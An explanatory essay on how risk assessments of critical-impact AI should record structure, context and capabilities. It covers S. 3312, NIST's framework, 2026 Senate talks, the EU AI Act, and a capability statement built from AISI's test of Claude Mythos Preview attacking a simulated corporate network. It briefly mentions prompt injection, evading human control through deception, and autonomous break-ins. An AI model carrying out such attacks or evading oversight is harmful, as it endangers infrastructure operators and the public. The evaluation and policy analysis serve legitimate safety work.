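# Structure, Context and Capabilities: What a Risk Assessment of a Critical-Impact Foundation Model Should Record

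## What the assessment asks for and where its wording comes from

A risk assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a documented judgement of which harms the system could cause, how likely they are and how severe. In November 2023, six US senators proposed a bill to make such assessments compulsory for AI systems of "critical impact", roughly those that could severely harm people's safety or basic rights. The bill required each assessment to describe the system's "structure, context, and capabilities", a phrase it only partly explains. Much of the wording comes from a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, had published earlier that year.

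### One model in two systems

A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. European Union law uses the similar term "general-purpose AI model". Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. An education firm uses the model in a homework tutor that has a chat window, a filter for unsuitable content and no connection to anything outside the conversation. A power company uses the same model in a control room, where it reads grid alarms, searches the operating manuals and proposes which lines to switch off.

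Both places use the same model, but their AI systems differ. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, data and safeguards through which people use it. The company that trained the model is the developer. The education firm and the power company are deployers, because they operate the model or offer it for use. One company can be both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot.

A wrong answer from the tutor may lose a pupil some marks, while a wrong switching proposal could cut the power to a hospital if an engineer follows it. An assessor would miss that difference by looking only at the model. Looking only at the setting isn't enough either, because if the model can write working attack code for grid software, somebody might extract that help through the homework tutor. An assessment needs to measure both what the model fails to do reliably, since errors in the control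 room depend on this, and the most it can do when a person tries hard to get it, since misuse depends on that.

### The 2023 bill

John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 3312, on 15 November 2023. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and four other senators joined him, for a total of three from each party. The accountability half of the bill classifies AI by use. Operators of large websites and apps would have to tell users when generative AI produces what they see. Deployers of "high-impact" systems, which make decisions about access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, would have to file a yearly transparency report. The heaviest duties, including the risk management assessment, would fall on deployers of "critical-impact" systems.

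Section 201 makes a system critical-impact if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to make decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect" on any of these:

- the collection of biometric data from people without their consent by biometric identification systems, live or after the fact;
- the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure, including infrastructure in space;
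- criminal justice.

The use must also pose a "significant risk" (a term the bill defines) to safety or constitutional rights. Systems that serve only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are exempt.

The homework tutor is plainly outside this definition. The control-room assistant is probably inside it if the software switches lines by itself. If the software only makes proposals and an engineer decides, this is less clear, because the 2023 definition covers systems that "make decisions" and does not mention systems that advise the people who make them.

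Section 206(a) requires a "critical-impact AI organization", which means a non-government deployer of a critical-impact system, to carry out the assessment. A private power company would therefore have to assess its assistant. A city-owned utility using the same software would not, though a private vendor operating the software for the city might. A developer that leaves deployment to others has the lesser duty of giving them information. The bill makes the two roles mutually exclusive, so a company that both builds and operates a system counts as its deployer and has to carry out the assessment.

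The deployer must perform the assessment at least 30 days before it makes the system publicly available, and must update it at least every two years while the system remains available. An update may report that nothing significant has changed. It must also give, as far as practicable, aggregate results on any significant deviation from the performance described in the previous assessment. The deployer has 90 days after completing an assessment to send a report to the Secretary of Commerce. If the deployer completed the assessment of a new system 30 days before release and took the full 90 days to report, the Secretary would receive the report 60 days after release.

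That order of events fits the Secretary's limited role under the bill. The Secretary could request clarification but could not stop a release over a report's contents. The assessment required documentation and disclosure but no approval. Violations could bring a fine of up to the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and intentional violations could also lead to a ban on deployment.

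The timing rule runs from the date on which the deployer makes a system "publicly available", but a power company never makes its control-room software available to the public. Read literally, the 2023 text therefore sets no date for the first assessment of that software, which is one of the clearest examples of a critical-impact system.

### How the wording follows NIST's framework

Under section 206(b), an assessment must describe how the organisation deals with four categories of matter "through a documented TEVV process" (testing, evaluation, validation and verification). One category is the system's structure, context and capabilities, and it has three sub-items.

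The sub-items closely follow NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function is divided into numbered categories, which are divided into subcategories. In the Map function, an organisation works out what the system is for, where it will run and what could go wrong. The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

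| NIST's Map function | S. 3312, section 206(b)(2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1: "Context is established and understood" | (A) "how the context was established and understood" | An outcome becomes an account of a process |
| Map 2: "Categorization of the AI system is performed" | No counterpart | The whole category is missing |
| Map 3: "AI capabilities, targeted usage, goals, and expected benefits and costs" | (B) "capabilities, targeted uses, goals, and expected costs and benefits" | The bill omits the comparison with "appropriate benchmarks" |
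| Map 4: "Risks and benefits are mapped for all components of the AI system" | (C) "how risks and benefits are mapped for each system component" | The bill omits the mention of third-party software and data |
| Map 5: "Impacts to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, and society are characterized" | No counterpart | The whole category is missing |

The neighbouring categories of section 206(b) confirm that the wording comes from NIST's framework. The one on organisational policy repeats the opening category of NIST's Govern function and its first four subcategories, nearly word for word and in order. The one on measurement opens with NIST's summary of the Measure function and then covers Measure 1, 2 and 3. Section 206 does not credit the framework, but section 203, on high-impact systems, requires deployers and developers to consider its best practices.

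The senators copied only the category headings from Map, so the subcategories are the best guide to what the headings were meant to cover. Under Map 1, an organisation records the system's intended purposes, the laws and expectations that apply, the places where it will run, the types of user and the assumptions behind these. It also records which specialists took part, why the business wants the system, and how much risk it will tolerate. In the control room, that would mean writing down that trained engineers use the assistant in shifts, that grid reliability rules apply, and that nobody has planned for its use during a cyberattack. Taken literally, the bill's version requires an account of how the company came to understand the context, which a company could provide as a list of workshops. The item's opening words also require a description of the context itself, and a sensible assessor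 would supply both.

Map 3 relates a system's capabilities to its use. Its subcategories call for the benefits of the intended functions, the costs of errors (including non-monetary costs), a scope of application that matches what the system can do, a way of checking that operators are proficient, and procedures for human oversight. Because the bill drops the benchmark comparison from this category, a power company could report that its assistant diagnoses most alarms correctly without reporting how often experienced engineers do. The bill's separate category on measurement does include the verb "benchmark", so the comparison still has a place in the assessment, but it no longer appears beside the capability it would put in perspective.

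Under Map 4, the organisation traces legal and technical risks through each part of the system and records the controls on each. For a deployer that buys access to a foundation model, the model is a third-party component, and usually the one the deployer knows least about. The phrase "each system component" is broad enough to include the model, and NIST's wording makes clear that it does.

The word "structure" does not come from the Map categories. Sub-item (C), on components, is the closest match. The bill is more specific about the word's meaning only where it lists what a developer must pass on to a deployer: the kinds of input and output the model handles, its size and its architecture. To decide what belongs under "structure", an assessor would have had to combine that list with the item on components.

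### What the bill left out of Map

Map 2 first covers the tasks the system will support and the methods it uses for them, such as classifiers, recommenders or generative models. It then covers the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output. It ends with scientific integrity: the design of the tests, the choice and suitability of the data, and whether a test measures what the tester thinks it measures.

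In the control room, the knowledge limits may be the most useful part of the file. Suppose the operator rebuilt a substation after the developer had finished training the model, and nobody added the new layout to the manuals that the assistant searches. The assistant may keep proposing switching steps for equipment that no longer exists. A list of capabilities would not reveal this, because the assistant can propose switching steps and does so well for the rest of the grid. Other parts of the bill provide some of what Map 2 would have supplied. Developers must disclose known limitations to deployers, and the definition of TEVV includes standards for the quality of test data. But section 206(b)(2) does not require the deployer to record the limits of the system's knowledge alongside its capabilities.

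The omission of Map 5 is harder to explain. Its first subcategory covers the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, harmful or beneficial, based on evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Its second covers staff and procedures for regular contact with the people concerned. Likelihood and magnitude are the core of any risk assessment, and they separate a critical system from an ordinary one. The bill does require "expected costs and benefits", and a later category covers plans to "minimize negative impacts", so an assessor could include an estimate of harm under either. But a company could follow the three sub-items exactly and describe its control-room assistant in full without estimating how often a bad proposal might cut power to homes, or how many homes would lose it.

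In July 2026, NIST's page for the framework still showed the 2023 text, with a notice that a revision was in progress. Even if the revision changes the wording or numbering, the bill's language comes from the 2023 version, the only one the senators had when they wrote it.

### The undefined foundation model and the 2024 rewrite

The 2023 text requires a description of the critical-impact system "or critical-impact foundation model", but Section 201 defines neither that phrase nor "foundation model". The phrase is hard to interpret because the bill's test for critical impact depends on use, and a foundation model has no particular use until somebody deploys it. It might mean the model underneath a critical-impact system, in which case the power company would describe the model because of its use in the control room. It might also mean a model whose abilities are dangerous wherever it runs.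 The first meaning fits the rest of the bill better, because every duty to assess falls on the deployer of a critical-impact system, and no clause sets a threshold of ability, size or computing power for a model by itself.

The Senate Commerce Committee deleted the phrase when it rewrote the bill in 2024. The substitute text, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), requires a description of only the critical-impact system and leaves the three sub-items unchanged. The assessment would then cover a foundation model as a component of a system and through the developer's documentation.

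The committee also fixed some of the problems with the definitions and deadlines. The first assessment would now be due 30 days before a system is "deployed or made publicly available", which covers a system deployed in a control room. A system would qualify if it made a decision or served to "substantially replace or facilitate" human decision-making, so an assistant that only proposes switching steps would probably count. The substitute drops space-based infrastructure and lists the remaining sectors, including energy, transport, communications and water. It also defines an "end user" as an organisation that obtains a system from a deployer that files the required report, and that uses the system without substantially modifying it. A power company that bought a finished assistant from such a vendor could therefore leave the assessment to the vendor, but a company that connected the model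 to its own grid data and tools might well have to do the assessment itself.

The largest change affecting the three-part description is in section 203. The 2023 version gave deployers of high-impact systems a separate list of contents for their transparency reports, including purpose, deployment context, input data and the testing done before release. The substitute replaces that list with the categories of the critical-impact assessment, including "structure, context, and capabilities" and the same three sub-items. If a university used the homework tutor's language model to decide which applicants to admit, the deployer of the admissions system would have to describe it under the same headings a power company uses for its control room. The rule would also cover banks, landlords, employers and insurers that use AI to make such decisions. It would still not cover the tutor itself, because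 helping a pupil with algebra does not decide anyone's access to education.

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, reported the substitute to the full Senate on 18 December 2024, where it became number 723 on the calendar. The 118th Congress ended about two weeks later without passing it, so the bill lapsed. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists bills on safeguards for high-risk AI among several that failed despite bipartisan support, but does not name S. 3312. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the private forums at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had senators meet technology executives. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

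### The Senate talks of 2026

Thune and Klobuchar returned to AI legislation in 2026, when Thune was majority leader. They negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee and had not sponsored S. 3312. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz had cancelled a markup (the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) before the August recess, giving child safety legislation as his reason.

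Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (11 September 2026) gives the most detailed account of the proposal, citing Senate aides and a lobbyist. Developers would owe a "duty of care" and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators were aiming to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological or nuclear weapons. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

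The 2026 proposal has little in common with S. 3312, and Reuters does not present it as a new version of that bill. The 2023 bill covered systems according to their use, put the main burden on deployers, and barred the Secretary from using an assessment to stop a release. The 2026 proposal would cover only the models with the most advanced capabilities and put the burden on their developers, and it could end in a government veto. No text was public in mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could check how the senators meant to define or measure "most advanced".

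On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go. Stan reported that one dispute was over who would run the safety tests; Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. President Trump argued that existing powers were enough, which suggested that he would not sign a bill. But Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, according to *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the November election.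 Cruz added that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Democrats then won both chambers in the election, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44 from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune and Cruz will therefore lose the posts from which they ran the talks. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz was hoping in November for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress". John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat and an original sponsor of S. 3312, was pressing his party's leaders for a select committee on AI and for robust third-party evaluation.

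House members have bills of their own, including the FRONTIER Act on oversight of advanced models and the AI Kill Switch Act. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year from offering them to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 4 December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts, with proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting. Lawmakers had not decided which of these ideas would go into a final bill, or whether federal rules should override state rules.

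## Why capability is judged first

The 2023 bill sorted AI by what people use it for, while the proposal that senators negotiated in 2026 would sort it by how advanced the model is. A test of intended use cannot classify a model that has no fixed use. Starting from capability fills this gap for deliberate misuse and for damage that an AI system does without anyone asking for it, but it works badly for harm by error, which depends first on the job people give the system.

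### A model with no fixed use

Companies used to train most models to solve a single problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes model and use at that time as "effectively one and the same", so a rule about the use was also a rule about the model. The same language model is behind both the homework tutor and the control-room assistant, so its developer has no single purpose to declare.

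The US policy team of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, criticised S. 3312 on this point in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). The team objected to the words "used or intended to be used". It argued that the definition should also cover reasonably expected uses, because intent is hard to prove and customers may well use a product in ways its designers never planned. It also wanted advanced general-purpose systems to count as critical-impact whatever their use, because they are "by definition multi-use" and can show abilities that nobody trained them for. It proposed including any system more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

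Adding expected uses would help with a developer that sells to utilities but claims it intended only office work. It would not help with an attacker who uses the homework tutor to write grid attack code, since nobody expects that use. A capability threshold would cover the attacker, but the institute's GPT-4-level threshold is outdated because many everyday commercial models now outperform GPT-4. The institute also gave little justification for that level beyond expert opinion and evidence of unexpected abilities in models of that class.

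The team found a related fault in the bill's definition of "significant risk", which requires a risk to combine severity, high intensity, high probability and long duration. An attack on a grid control system may be improbable but catastrophic, so a deployer could argue that it falls outside the definition. The institute suggested that any one of the four characteristics should be enough. Taken literally, that would include harms that are merely frequent, though they would still have to arise in one of the bill's listed uses. The committee's 2024 rewrite continued to classify systems by the decisions they make or support.

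US policy had already defined a class of models by capability. President Biden's autumn 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. In a 2026 collection of AI definitions from Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe this as a move "from regulating what AI does to governing what it can do". The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

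### The argument for starting with capability

The case for looking at capability before use runs as follows:

1. A model cannot contribute to a harm that needs an ability it lacks. If nobody can get working attack code for grid software out of the language model, then neither the homework tutor nor the control-room assistant adds to that danger, whoever is typing.
2. Testers can measure capability before anyone knows the uses. The developer can ask for attack code in a sealed test environment while it still has no customers.
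3. One finding serves many deployments. If a thousand companies build on the model, each can rely on the developer's result and spend its own effort on what is peculiar to its setting.
4. Nobody can recall released weights. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A dangerous ability that comes to light after publication stays available.
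5. An assessor should therefore establish what the model can do before its release, and let the result decide which uses need the closest attention.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about missing abilities. The other premises, which concern cost and timing, would give no reason to test capability if it had no bearing on harm. The premise about missing abilities is close to a tautology, but applying it takes care because the assessor has to show that an ability is absent. A model that fails a plain request may succeed once it has a search tool, a hundred attempts or some extra training. The assessor therefore needs to know the model's maximum capability, which is the best performance testers obtain when they try hard to draw it out (a process called elicitation). Success proves that the ability exists, but even after elicitation, a failure shows only that these testers did not find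 it.

*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or once deployers interact with it. Test results from before the release are therefore provisional, and the developer has to be ready to revise them.

Piorkowski and colleagues support the claim that one finding applies to many deployments. They argue that risks such as false statements and toxic output remain inherent to a model when its use changes, so an organisation need not identify them again. They add that fine-tuning and guardrails can make those risks more or less relevant. This qualification is more serious for dangerous abilities. If the power company connects the model to a tool that scans networks for weaknesses, the combination may do things that the developer never saw when testing the model alone.

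The premise about weights applies fully only when the weights are public or stolen. Lenhart and colleagues note that weights and training code are far harder to track than uranium stocks. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model or add a filter, so discovering a dangerous ability late is less serious.

### NIST's order: context before capability

NIST's Map function lists context before capabilities, and S. 3312 keeps that order. But NIST says the framework's actions are not "necessarily an ordered set of steps" and that organisations may perform the functions in any order.

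The objection is stronger as a point about method. According to NIST, risk management is difficult without contextual knowledge. The Measure function therefore begins with metrics for the risks listed under Map, starting with the most significant. A tester cannot measure capability in general. Somebody first has to decide that attack code for grid software is worth testing for, and that decision comes from knowing that grids run on software and that people attack them.

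*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework for developers of models without a fixed use. Where NIST asks for intended purposes and settings, the profile calls for developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, including help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the framework's Measure function, it calls for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to find dangerous capabilities.

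This suggests that assessors can start with a rough list of conceivable harms, then test capabilities, and then consider the details of a particular deployment. They can still test capabilities before they know who will deploy the model, but they need some idea of what people might do with it.

### IBM's order: use decides which risks matter

Piorkowski and colleagues argue that a model's use is "the primary determinant of possible risks". They give the example of a model that rarely produces a false summary. Its error rate matters little if someone is summarizing a film review, but may matter a great deal if the document is a legal contract. An assessor who knows only the error rate cannot tell how much it matters.

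Their trial method uses questionnaires. A project owner first describes the problem, the users, the people affected and the inputs. Once the organisation has chosen a model, a data scientist reports what the developer's documents and public benchmarks reveal about it, and may answer "Not found in the documentation". Where there is no evidence about a risk either way, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag it for review. They developed the questions for five risks:

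- false statements;
- toxic output;
- prompt injection, in which someone words an input so as to manipulate the model's behaviour;
- restrictions on how a customer may use the model;
- personal information in the data.

These are mostly risks to a product's owner or users, and the argument holds for them. None of the five is the risk that a stranger obtains dangerous help, and the intended purpose tells an assessor much less about that risk. One of their examples is a question-answering chatbot at a tourist attraction's visitor centre. If the underlying model can write attack code, a visitor might get some with a cleverly worded request, even though the chatbot isn't meant to provide it.

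Context affects how likely misuse is, because it includes whether outsiders can type into the chatbot. The questionnaire includes a question about this, and it lists prompt injection as a concern because members of the public will use the product and can see how it responds. The model's maximum capability still limits how much help a misuser can get, regardless of the chatbot's official purpose.

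### A weak model in charge of a power grid

Suppose the power company replaces its assistant with a much weaker model and lets it switch lines without asking an engineer. The new model cannot write attack code or follow a plan of more than a few steps, so testers looking for dangerous capabilities would find none. But the model then misreads an alarm and disconnects a healthy line. The neighbouring lines overload, and part of a city loses power.

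The premise about missing abilities is still true here, but it offers no protection, because the only ability needed to cause the harm is sending a command to a switch. The danger comes from giving a system that makes poor decisions the authority to act. Critical impact therefore does not require high capability, and a test of capability alone would miss this system.

Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation, writing in the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, finds the same oversight in EU law. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks "competently". Adams reads this as assuming that only competent models pose risks worth regulating, and counters that, for humans, "incompetence is often a cause for regulation".

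The Future of Life Institute also wanted Congress to presume that any system used in one of the listed functions poses a significant risk, which would cover the grid controller however weak its model. The Institute's recommendations amount to two separate tests, one that judges general-purpose systems by capability and one that judges all other systems by use.

NIST's framework also covers harm caused by error. Under Measure, an organisation must show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results hold outside the conditions under which it developed the technology. It must also show that the system can "fail safely", particularly when made to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. The weak grid controller would probably fail such a test if the testers knew what it would control and could reproduce the alarms of a bad night.

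Some errors are too widespread for one deployer to see. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures across high-stakes settings, along with misuse and loss of control, as possible causes of severe harm. If twenty utilities use the same model, one blind spot could produce the same wrong proposal in twenty control rooms during the same heatwave. Each utility would have tested only its own system. The developer therefore needs to study reliability too, even though it cannot know every job its customers will give the model.

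### Maximum capability and reliable performance

The right starting point depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, an assessor should begin with capability, because attackers ignore the intended use and the model's abilities limit how much it can help them. The assessor should also begin with capability for harmful autonomous action, in which an AI system does damage while trying to complete a task, for example by breaking into another company's computer. No description of intended use would list such an act, so the assessor has to ask what the system could do with its abilities and tools.

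For harm by error, the assessor should start with the system's job, work out which mistakes would matter and who would catch them, and then test for those mistakes. These tests measure reliable performance, which is what the system does correctly nearly every time under the conditions of use.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why maximum capability cannot stand in for it. Suppose the language model writes working attack code in 2% of attempts. That sounds like a poor result, but an attacker who can check whether the code works needs only one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

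1 − 0.98^*n*

which comes to 64% for 50 attempts and 98% for 200. Now suppose the same model proposes correct switching steps 98% of the time. That sounds good, but the formula now gives the chance of at least one wrong proposal: again 64% after 50 proposals and 98% after 200. The attacker can discard 49 failures and keep one success, while the power company may have to live with the consequences of one failure among 49 successes.

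Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker may meet the same obstacle every time, and the control-room assistant may do well for months and then fail repeatedly in an unusual storm. This clustering makes both probabilities lower than the formula suggests, but the power company may be no safer, because ten wrong proposals in one night can do more damage than ten spread over a year.

An average test score measures neither the most a model can do nor what it can do reliably. If the model solves 70% of a set of grid problems, testers with better tools might have got it to solve 90%, and the 30% it missed might include every problem of one kind. A description should therefore give the maximum and the reliable level separately, with the conditions for each. An assessor of autonomous action needs both, because the maximum indicates how much damage the system could do outside its instructions,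 and the reliability tests can measure how consistently it stays within them.

### How the EU AI Act combines capability, structure and reach

The AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal that classified systems by intended purpose. After ChatGPT and similar tools became popular in late 2022, lawmakers also had to cover models with many shifting purposes. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, the Council of member governments preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct, and the Commission proposed heavier duties for models with high-impact capabilities. The final law sets basic duties for nearly all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk".

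The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page base that category on capability. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A systemic risk is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

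The EU definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with one another, whereas the US executive order named dangerous tasks. The EU definition would cover the leading models even if all of them were harmless. It could also drop a model that newer ones had overtaken, even though the older model could help an attacker as much as before.

Under Article 51, in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can fall into the systemic-risk category in two ways. The first is if an evaluation with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, finds high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The second is if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from a scientific panel, that the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent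 to high-impact capabilities.

The words "or an impact" weaken the link to capability. In the official reasoning, systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities", but significant market impact through reach is an alternative ground. In its explanation of the law, the European Commission describes the power of designation as a way to capture models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones. The Commission could therefore designate a less capable model that a very large number of people use.

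When it makes such a decision, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. The adopted text from the Council of the European Union gives them in a plain list, and the table sorts them by the kind of evidence they supply.

| Kind of evidence | Criterion in Annex XIII | What it adds to the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | (a) Number of parameters | An indirect sign of ability |
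| Structure | (b) Quality or size of the data set | An indirect sign of ability |
| Structure | (c) Computation used for training, or stand-ins such as estimated cost, time or energy | An indirect sign of ability |
| Structure | (d) Kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | A guide to which harms are possible |
| Capability | (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks done without extra training, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Direct evidence of ability |
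| Reach | (f) High impact on the internal market, presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access | The scale on which harm could spread |
| Reach | (g) Number of registered end-users | The scale on which harm could spread |

Some criteria fit more than one category. Criterion (d) also mentions thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, and the tools in criterion (e) depend partly on the system around the model. The annex does not weight the criteria or rank capability above the other categories. Four of the seven criteria concern structure, perhaps because parameters and computation are easier to count than abilities.

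The criteria don't include an error rate, so the weak model in charge of the grid could enter the systemic-risk category only through its reach, however often it failed. Lenhart and colleagues report that participants in work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models debated whether errors and discrimination can be risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities when a general-purpose model causes them, since they also occur in much older kinds of AI system.

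The Act deals with errors mainly through separate rules for high-risk systems, which it classifies by use. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the law lists sensitive uses in eight areas, and the Commission must review the list every year. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The technical file for a high-risk system must explain why the performance metrics suit that system, so the assessment covers reliable performance.

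The two sets of rules can leave a gap. Lenhart and colleagues repeat an example from Boine and Rolnick (2025), in which a schoolteacher uses a general language model to evaluate pupils. The teacher may have turned the model into a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then have the provider's duties. The school would need to know how often the model marks work wrongly. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum information that a model's developer must give to those who build it into their own systems. It covers intended tasks, architecture, formats and training data, but does not mention error rates.

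## How to describe a capability

An assessor needs to know which tasks a model can do, how often it completes them and what help it had. If the power company asks what its language model could do for an attacker, and the developer replies only that the model is "strong at cyber tasks", the assessor can't use the answer because it gives none of these details.

A score on a general index would look more exact but would not be much more useful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. A model that gains five points may have become slightly better at writing attack code, or far better. Named tasks avoid much of this problem, because taking over a particular test network is the same achievement for every model.

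### The parts of a capability statement

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results detailed enough to fill in nearly all of a capability statement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which testers directed the model, made by the US company Anthropic, to attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full takeover requires 32 steps across many machines. The table lists what an assessor should record and what AISI reported. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and a checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

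| Part | What to record | Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The job, and the kinds of job it stands for | Take over a simulated corporate network |
| Success criterion | What counts as finished | All 32 steps, from start to finish |
| Success rate | Successes, attempts and an interval | 3 of 10 (95% interval 7% to 65%) |
| Tools and budget | Software, access and computing per attempt | Network access; up to 100 million tokens |
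| Safeguards | Whether the model's refusals and filters were on, and whether the target had defences | No active defenders; model's own safeguards not stated |
| Human comparison | The time, cost or quality of a person's work on the same task | About 20 hours, by estimate |
| Version and date | The exact checkpoint and when testers ran it | First checkpoint tested; model announced 7 April 2026 |

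AISI did not publish the interval, which follows from its counts. With these entries, "strong at cyber tasks" becomes:

*In AISI's spring 2026 test, the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended, simulated 32-step corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval 7% to 65%). It had network access, an instruction to attack and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI did not state whether the model's own safeguards were on.*

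The power company can tell from the last sentence what to ask next. If the safeguards were off, the result is closer to what someone who stole a copy of the model could do than to what a paying customer could do.

Quite different results could have supported the same vague claim. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that includes operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). The power company would care most about this test, but AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

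A capability statement should include the computing budget because more computing usually brings more success. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so its maximum capability is probably higher than these attempts suggest. The statement should also include the tools, because the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, can change the result.

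Comparing a model with people restores the benchmark that the 2023 bill dropped from NIST's wording. Such comparisons usually measure time, but METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has also tried measuring cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared how much people and AI agents would have to spend to speed up a language model's training by the same amount. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain, a figure METR calls very uncertain. AI agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

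Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested how well six models did tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The power company would probably want a similar comparison for its control room, with its own engineers setting the standard.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but models with quite different underlying rates could easily produce the same result. The exact 95% interval, which covers the rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. The model would score three or more successes only 2.5% of the time if its true rate were 6.7%, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were about 65%.

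AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model, tested later, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The exact interval for that result is about 26% to 88%. Although the newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the earlier one, these attempts alone don't establish that it was better at this network. If the two checkpoints were equally good, and chance alone decided how their nine successes fell across the twenty attempts, the newer one would still get six or more of them about 18% of the time. There was further evidence of progress, because the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

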